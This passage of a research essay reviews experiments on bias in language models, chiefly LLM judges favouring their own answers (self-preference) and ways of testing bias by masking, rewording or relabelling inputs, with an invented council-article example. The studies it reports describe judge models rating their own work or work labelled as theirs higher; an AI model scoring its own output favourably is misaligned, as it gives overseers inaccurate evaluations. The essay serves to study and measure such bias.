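| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |

Only Llama-4-Scout favoured itself, and by far less than the original 35.3% suggests. Across four earlier experimental designs, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging. Some of the remaining bias is substantial, especially in larger models. This criticism applies less to the synonym experiment because it compares the same judge before and after a small edit. However, the high starting rates in that experiment do not measure self-preference.

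### Restyling both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, changed the style of both answers. They allow for quality by comparing the judge with a panel of three other models, which they call gold judges:

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%. By this measure, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's judgements alone (50.0%) would suggest self-preference. The gold judges are an imperfect standard, because they agreed with human raters on only 74 of 100 individual comparisons, even though the overall win rates were close (66% from the judges and 63% from the humans).

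Chen and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same humorous or attractive style, and removed it from the gold panel. Self-preference fell in all four of the cases they describe:

| Judge | New style | Original answers | Restyled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
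| Llama-3.1-70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

A base model is one not yet trained to follow instructions. The test used 500 instructions, so the drop from 2.0 to 1.2 points amounts to about four answers and could easily be due to chance. The drop for the small Llama model is much more convincing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may cause the remaining bias. To check that restyling preserved content, they plotted numerical representations of one model's answers before and after restyling, and the two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that the answers stayed on the same topics, but a wrong number or a lost qualification might not be visible in it.

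#### Are larger models more biased?

Poor judging may also contribute to the remaining bias. Subtracting the gold judges' win rate corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the ability of the judge. Suppose the gold judges prefer a weak model's answers in 10% of comparisons, and the model itself judges at random. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time, so its measured self-preference will be 40 percentage points even though it has no preference for them.

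This seems to have happened with the smallest models. Chen and colleagues measured a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that larger models are less biased. Roytburg and colleagues used the same answers but compared the judge's preference for its own inferior answers with its preference for another model's. This reversed the order:

| Judge | Preference for its own inferior answers | Excess over another model's inferior answers |
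|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose between answers almost at random, regardless of who wrote them. The largest model chose inferior answers less often, but when it did, authorship mattered more. This resolves most of the conflict with Mahbub and Feng, who found more harmful self-preference in larger models.

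### Removing the prose

Restyling leaves traces of the original wording. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by giving the judges no model-written text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a list of 200. Each constraint was a ready-made sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. All ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

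These selections resemble neutralised facts because they all draw on the same sentences and differ only in which ones they include. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the judges could have recognised their own selections or agreed with the choices in them.

Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher, on average, than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues used a regression to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and how generously each judge scored. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges and 0.003 points after they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

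The exclusion is reasonable because a judge that rates everything alike will seem to favour its own selections if others rate them poorly, as will a judge that chooses at random. But the result applies only to the average. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the average was no longer significant, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. Individual judges also differed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reports a similar split from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), in which 20 judges compared equally good answers and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other.

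#### Adding a label

Chae and colleagues next paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed each selection under both labels, giving these average ratings:

| Actual source | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges rated selections higher when told that the selections were their own, and the label changed the rating by about 0.43 points. The judges favoured selections labelled as their own even when the label was false, so this bias differs from favouring one's own work without being told whose it is. The table can't show that the actual source has no effect, because the researchers chose pairs with nearly equal ratings.

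The label also affected the ratings of 90 research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had rewritten in a common style. It raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. On 200 of their medical questions, showing the models' names reduced self-preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Their labels named each model, whereas Chae's marked the judge's own work as its own. GPT-5.6 Sol may not identify itself by that name, and a model's reputation could also affect its ranking. Ansari's judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae's rated one selection at a time. An experiment that used both kinds of label on the same answers could show which difference matters.

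### Own style without own opinion

Chae and colleagues removed the judge's style. Żatuchin studied nearly the opposite case, reanalysing an experiment in which texts shared the same facts but kept each model's style. Five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films, and all five usually preferred the model-written ones. For example, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

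Żatuchin then calculated how much more often a judge model chose its own text than the text's general appeal and the judge's general preference for model-written text would predict. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 4.6), so any preference for the judge's own style was small. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but the calculations use public data.

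For comparison, Żatuchin applied the same method to an experiment in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The extra share for a model's own passage was 14.8 points. That passage also restated the answer the model already favoured, so the result fits the idea that agreement matters more than style. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment covered only four models and related models favoured each other's passages almost as much as their own.

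The experiments left different possible causes in place:

| Experiment | What it removed or matched | What could still cause self-preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Names | Style and opinion | 1.22 places out of eight |
| Mahbub and Feng, synonyms | Two of the judge's words | Most of the style, and opinion | Smaller |
| Mahbub and Feng, paraphrase | Most differences in style | Opinion, or a weakened rival answer | Larger |
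| Chen and colleagues | Most differences in style | Opinion, traces of style, or poor judging | Smaller but still present |
| Żatuchin | Differences in facts | Style | None detected |
| Chae and colleagues, no labels | All prose | Choice of constraints | None detected on average |

Shared opinion could explain why self-preference survives a change of style in question answering but is hard to detect in the last two experiments. A judge that has chosen option B has a reason to reject an answer that argues for C, but no comparable reason to reject a product description with the same facts or a different set of story ideas. Opinion is not the whole explanation, though, because swapping in two synonyms reduces the bias without changing the opinion. Chae's result is also hard to reconcile with a broad version of the theory, since a model's choice of story constraints presumably reflects its taste.

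The cause of the strong self-preference in the current models Ansari tested is still unknown. Researchers could have an uninvolved model extract and neutralise the facts in all eight medical answers, then ask the same judges to rank the neutralised versions. If GPT-5.6 Sol still placed its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did, its style would be an unlikely cause. Its choice of facts and its medical opinion would still be possible explanations. To separate those two, researchers would need answers that recommend the same treatment for different reasons.

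## What stable scores show about where a bias comes from

In the invented study of 200 pairs of council articles, the bias score was 8.0 points against the Harbour Party on the full text and 6.9 on the neutralised facts. The small drop suggests that most of the bias doesn't come from how journalists described the party's leaders. It is much weaker evidence that the model marks the leaders down for what they did.

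If every version reports the same facts, the neutralised facts contain no loaded words, and an equivalence test rules out a drop in the gap large enough to matter, then the model can produce the gap without loaded words. If those words were necessary, removing them would have shrunk the gap.

A score can look stable even when the input format affects it, because separate effects can partly cancel out. If neutral wording narrows the gap by 3 points, but the extractor loses facts in the Harbour Party's favour and widens it by 2, the score falls by only 1 point.

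Stable scores across formats do not prove that the model is relying on the content, because neutralised facts retain more than content. They still have a topic, may contain clues to the party, and may describe an event the model learned about in training.

### "Not needed" does not mean "no effect"

A cue can influence a model even if removing it changes nothing, because another cue may be enough to produce the same gap. Suppose the model takes 8 points off Harbour Party leaders if an article uses loaded wording or mentions an ignored petition, but never takes the points off twice. The bias scores would be:

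| | Petition mentioned | Petition left out |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | 8 | 8 |
| Neutral wording | 8 | 0 |

A researcher who compares input formats but keeps the petition in all of them sees the score stay at 8 and wrongly concludes that wording doesn't matter. Deleting the petition from the original articles also leaves the score at 8, which leads a colleague to the equally mistaken conclusion that the facts don't matter. They would discover their mistakes only by testing a version with neither the loaded wording nor the petition. This matters because the party would still lose 8 points to loaded wording in any article that contains no damaging facts. Researchers can check for this by adding loaded words to articles about uneventful decisions.

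The same limit applies to the opposite inference, that a bias comes from wording because it is stable across content. Bui and colleagues concluded that models' bias against German dialects came largely from the dialect itself, because the topics of their texts made little difference. This shows that the bias doesn't require any single topic, but their Wikipedia texts covered too narrow a range to show that content never matters.

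### Rival explanations and how to test them

Even if the model is responding to the facts, those facts may differ because the councils really performed differently or because journalists chose less flattering facts about one party. Other explanations don't involve the meaning of the facts. The table gives a test for each explanation.

| Possible source of the remaining 6.9 points | Test | Result that would support it |
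|---|---|---|
| Harbour Party councils performed worse | Compare councils that independent auditors rated equally | The gap disappears |
| Journalists chose less flattering facts about them | Add the facts that other outlets reported, in neutral wording | The gap shrinks |
| The model guesses the party from clues | Do an identity swap on the neutralised facts, stating each party in turn | The ratings follow the stated party |
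| The model recognises the council or the event | Replace names, places and dates with invented ones | The gap shrinks |
| The model has a fixed opinion of a topic, such as spending cuts, that is more common in Harbour Party articles | Give the topic but no document | Leaders linked to that topic still get low ratings |
| The extractor treated the parties differently | Use a second extractor | The gap changes |

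No single test can show where the bias comes from. For example, equal audit results would make a real difference in performance unlikely, but the gap in scores could still come from the choice of facts or from the model guessing the party.

#### Clues to identity

An identity swap on neutralised facts is the best first test because it separates explanations that depend on the leader's identity from those that don't. If the ratings change with the stated party, the model could have produced the gap in the masked version by guessing the party from leftover clues. If the stated party makes no difference, a guessed one probably doesn't either, and the researcher can look for the cause in the facts and the extractor.

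Whether such clues survive can depend on the characteristic. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested German résumés written by language models, after removing identifying details and rewording gendered language. Gender was still easy to predict, but ethnicity was hard. The words that revealed gender were gender-neutral, such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), so a search for gendered words would have missed them. A researcher who checked only for ethnicity would have wrongly concluded that these changes had hidden the applicants' identities.

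#### Recognising a document or event

Masking a text often fails to stop a model from recalling its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, even after researchers had masked the text or told the models to ignore later information. Masking probably works better on obscure documents. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found a low risk of models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court rulings.

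Invented details are a stronger safeguard. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised American court opinions by having GPT-4o-mini replace the case names and citations with plausible invented ones, leaving the facts and structure unchanged. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) takes replacement details from other texts. Invented names are usually better for a bias test, because a company or town name taken from another text has its own associations.

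But invented names can have associations too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Each country appeared in both roles, so the facts could not favour either. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China. When the countries were invented, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Qwen had no facts about these countries to recall, so the sound of a name was enough to influence its ratings. Invented names for a test of recognition should therefore have no obvious link to either group.

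Another test is to compare articles about events before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The training data can't cover the later events, so if the gap between the parties is 7 points on the earlier articles and 1 point on the later ones, recognition is a plausible cause. The comparison assumes that the news about the two parties was otherwise similar in both periods.

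Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used the same logic on financial forecasts. GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of investor calls and estimated the chance that a ratings agency would downgrade the company's credit within a year. If the model had relied on its memory of what happened, its estimates should have been better for calls before the cutoff. Wu and colleagues found little sign of this with either the original or the masked transcripts.

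#### Opinions about the topic

A prompt without a document shows how much of the gap exists even when the model has no article to work from. The researcher could ask for a rating of "a council leader who closed a swimming pool", first without a party and then with each party's name. If this leader gets 50 when no party is named and the average leader gets 60, the topic itself lowers the rating. If naming the Harbour Party lowers it further, the model is also biased against the party.

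Pairing articles about similar decisions should remove most of the effect of topic, but not the effect of an opinion about how one party handled it. Even if the prompt without a document produces a 7-point gap, the facts alone could also be enough to produce it. Giving the model unusually favourable facts about the Harbour Party would show whether evidence can change its rating. Shared belief raises the same problem in tests of self-preference.

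#### Bias added by the rewriter

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows why a second rewriter is useful. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 American complaints about financial companies in 36 styles. The styles imitated the writing of people of different ages, levels of education, social classes and areas, and both models were told to preserve every fact. A system called Jev then estimated the probability of three outcomes for each complaint: no action, a remedy without money, or compensation.

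Among versions of the same complaint, the choice of rewriter accounted for 47% of the variation in Jev's estimated chance of compensation, while consistent effects of the imitated person accounted for 1.6%. But Jev gave slightly more generous outcomes to the older, college-educated and higher-class styles with both rewriters, so neither rewriter alone was responsible for the gaps between groups.

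Checking the facts also takes more than one model, because the result depends on which model does the checking. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals to find changes that could affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but both flagged only 1.8%.

#### Bias from the answer options

The order of the answer options can also create a stable gap. If the researcher always lists the Harbour Party leader after a rival, a model that tends to pick the first option will favour the rival in every input format. Chen and Xiao point out that fairness audits typically don't check for this tendency. Showing each pair of leaders in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect.

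### What each pattern of scores suggests

Scores that change between input formats also have several possible causes. The invented bias scores below are in the order full text, filtered text, extracted facts and neutralised facts. Positive scores again mean a bias towards the rivals.

| Pattern | Example | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8, 8, 8, 8 | The model doesn't need the removed wording | Identity swap on the neutralised facts |
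| Falls when names are masked | 8, 3, 3, 3 | The model responds to names or labels | Swap the names in the full text |
| Falls at extraction | 8, 8, 3, 3 | The model responds to style or layout, or the extractor lost facts | Put the original sentences in a list, and count the lost facts for each party |
| Falls at neutral rewording | 8, 8, 8, 3 | The model responds to loaded words | Put the loaded words back |
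| Rises | 4, 4, 6, 8 | The editing removed something that had helped the Harbour Party | Restore the removed parts one at a time |
| Reverses | 4, 3, 1, −4 | The rewriter added a slant, or the original wording hid an opposite bias | Try other rewriters and other neutral styles |

A real study may show a mixture of these patterns. One example of a rising score is GigaChat-Max, which favoured the American view more strongly when Salnikov and colleagues left out the country labels.

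#### A falling gap and a reversed one

Priest found both a falling and a reversing pattern in the same experiment. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 500 of the complaints, in all 36 styles, into one plain, polite style. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then decided them again. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (compensation), some of the gaps changed as follows:

| System and gap | Original styles | One plain style |
|---|---|---|
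| GPT-4o-mini: college − high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini: high − low social class | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev: old − young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev: college − high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

For GPT-4o-mini, this supports style as the cause of the bias. Adding or removing important facts still changed its decisions almost as much after the rewriting as before, so the rewriting did not just make it less responsive overall. However, GPT-4o-mini both rewrote and decided the complaints, so the test is worth repeating with another rewriter. A later rerun on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the drop.

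Jev's reversal reappeared in the rerun. It may have come from traces of the original style left in the plain versions, especially in their vocabulary, or from the plain style itself. Priest also had the complaints rewritten in formal business language and in simple everyday language, and Jev's average gaps across all three styles were within 0.001 of zero. Since the age gap was −0.012 in the plain style, it must have averaged about +0.006 in the other two. The direction of the bias depended on which "neutral" style the rewriter used, so a researcher who had tried only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Jev.

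All these gaps are tiny, at most 0.031 on a two-point scale, so GPT-4o-mini's 94% drop for education amounted to only 0.029 points.

#### When a fall comes from lost information

A bias score may fall because the model has less information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs are more bad news for a struggling retailer but may be a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company. If a program masks the company and the number, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model can't tell them apart.

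In Wu and colleagues' experiment, masking made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts of credit downgrades worse even for calls after its knowledge cutoff, so the masking had removed useful information as well as identities. They had the model rate ten risk factors for each transcript and quote the supporting passage. They attribute about 41% of the loss to missing or different evidence and 59% to the model reading the same passage differently. Checking only whether a fact survived masking would miss this second effect. Company names and numbers carried much more of the useful information than place names did.

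The same could happen with council articles. If masking makes every council look average, the gap between parties will shrink even if that gap reflected real differences in performance. Researchers can check for this if they have an independent measure of performance, such as audit results. If the ratings also become worse at predicting those results, masking has removed useful information, and the lower bias score may not mean that the model is any fairer.

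### Where in training a bias arises

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers use example answers, people's ratings and other feedback to turn this *base model* into a chatbot. The instructions in the prompt then influence each answer. A test of input formats changes only the document, so a stable gap can't show whether pre-training, post-training or the instructions produced it.

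Stable scores also don't rule out loaded language in the training data as the original cause of the bias. A model might have read thousands of hostile articles about the Harbour Party in pre-training and learned to expect incompetence from its leaders. It could then give them low ratings even when shown only neutral facts, so removing loaded language from the new articles would make no difference.

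#### Following a bias through training

To find when a bias appears, researchers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. It used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

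On one set of sentence pairs, the smallest OLMo 2 model preferred the stereotyped version 46% of the time before training and 58% after 20,000 steps. In its main training run, most of the increase came in the first 7% of pre-training, about when its general language skills were also improving fastest. The overall rate changed little after that, including during post-training.

Yahia and colleagues suspected that the models were picking up stereotypes from words that often appear together. They tested this in samples of the training text with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures whether two words occur near each other more often than chance would predict:

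PMI(Italy, lazy) = log₂ [P(Italy and lazy together) / (P(Italy) × P(lazy))]

"Together" means within 40 words. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the non-stereotyped word from that of the stereotyped one:

difference = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

The frequency of "Italy" cancels out. For example, if "Italy" appeared near 0.3% of the uses of "lazy" and 0.15% of the uses of "diligent" (invented figures), the difference would be log₂(0.3/0.15) = 1.

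They then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in pairs with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relationship before training. The relationship became consistently positive after 2,000 steps in both model families they examined, and in OLMo 2 it largely persisted through post-training.

This is good evidence that stereotypes in these models reflect associations in their training text, but it doesn't prove that the associations caused them. Words that appear together may also share a wider context that influences the model. A direct test would be to remove passages linking Italy with laziness, retrain the model and check whether that stereotype weakens.

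The study's closest experiment compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data, and the results were hard to predict. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit reduced gender stereotypes on both sets of sentences, but it moved racial stereotypes in opposite directions on the two sets. Results also varied across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On one set of sentences, the overall rate varied by about 4 percentage points, while the rate for physical appearance varied by 19, though that category is less reliable because it has only 72 pairs.

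Post-training had modest effects. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues also disrupted each model's processing of the group word, then restored the model's internal activity at different points. Activity copied from the base model restored the chatbot's preference about as well as the chatbot's own activity did, and the same was true in the other direction, so post-training had left most of the mechanism in place.

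Two other studies suggest that bias comes from pre-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models mostly kept the cognitive biases of their base versions, even after training on different sets of instructions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the political views in training data correlated strongly with models' own answers, and that this was already true of most base models.

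#### A bias that appeared later

Bladon and Bent reached the opposite conclusion about countries. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions in English. The base version of Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China. After post-training, its odds of choosing China over the other country were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model towards China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western.

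The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the result for Qwen. Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Even Qwen chose China only about half the time when it had to explain its reasoning first, though its underlying probabilities still leaned towards China. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

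Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may also have preferences this test doesn't reveal, because base models have not learned to answer questions. They can't tell which part of post-training caused the change, or whether developers intended it. They blame "the humans, not the data" in their title, but post-training also uses data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of people's ratings from that of the other post-training material.

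These findings can both be right. Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, while Bladon and Bent asked it to take sides. Post-training is meant to change how models answer questions, so it could easily affect Bladon and Bent's test more. Bias about countries may also behave differently from social stereotypes. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

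#### The effect of the prompt

Instructions can change a gap that looks stable across documents. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China fell by roughly half. But Salnikov and colleagues found that similar simple instructions had only a limited effect on bias about historical events.

The language of the prompt can also matter. The French model Mistral disfavoured France in English and slightly favoured it in French. But in English, the model put only about 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 60% in French, so part of the shift may be a measurement problem.

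To find the source of the 6.9-point gap, a researcher would have to give the same neutralised facts to a base model and its post-trained version, under several neutral instructions. A gap in the base model would point to pre-training. If the gap appeared only in the post-trained version, post-training would be the likelier source, provided the base model could do the task. If it appeared under some instructions but not others, the prompt would be at least part of the cause.

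### Associations inside the model

A bias score of zero in every input format can also mislead, because a model may associate a group with lower ability without showing it in its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in three small models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and beginners ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' gave a direction, e, that stood for expertise. The expertise score for a new text is how far its activity, h, lies in that direction:

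expertise score = (h · e) / |e|

The models then answered questions from 20 professions, with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman" after each question. Changing the user's stated race or gender changed the expertise score but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. The differences did not always follow stereotypes. For example, one model, Gemma-2-9B, gave high scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income.

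Fuentes and Mueller found a similar contrast in hiring. The models assessed 111 résumés for a computing job, with names that suggested different races and genders. The expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. To check that the direction could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the models' internal activity or subtracted it:

| Model | Hired with expertise subtracted | Hired normally | Hired with expertise added |
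|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring, but this doesn't mean that the natural differences between groups would, because the researchers may have changed the activity far more than a name does. Llama normally hired 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap between groups, and the applicants it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired.

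The result is still a reason to be cautious about an audit that finds no bias, because a harder choice, such as picking one applicant from many, might reveal an association that a yes-or-no question doesn't.

#### Formal language as a stand-in for a group

Masking names would do little to reduce a model's stereotypes if they depended on other cues in the text. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) searched Gemma-2-9B for the internal features behind its stereotypes about professions. They asked the model to match names and professions with races and genders, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activity into smaller features that are easier to interpret. They then switched off the features that contributed most to its answers.

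Switching off features identified from the task of matching names with races reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2%, while accuracy at matching names with races fell by only 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. The model could therefore stereotype less and still match names with groups. But switching off the features that contributed most to its answers about education increased its bias on that task by 75.5%.

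The top 100 features responded to formal phrases, technical terms and academic language, not to explicit mentions of a group. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses sophisticated language as a proxy for competence and links such language to particular groups because of patterns in its training data.

That link is their interpretation. The prompts contained only lists of names and professions, so the experiment did not test whether a formally written text makes the model associate it with a particular group. Priest's complaints are closer to such a test, but they don't clearly support the idea. GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the rewritten complaints as written by a young person and 92% as written by someone with a college education, yet its decisions still varied with the style. Either the style affected its decisions without the model inferring a group, or its labels did not reliably reflect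 what it had inferred.

If formal language does stand in for a group, extraction could shrink the gap by putting everyone's text into the same formal style, even if it left every name in place. A researcher could test this by writing the same facts in formal and plain language, then measuring the rating and the group that the model infers. If the two change together, the model may be using style as a clue to identity. If only the rating changes, the model is more likely to be reacting to the formality itself.
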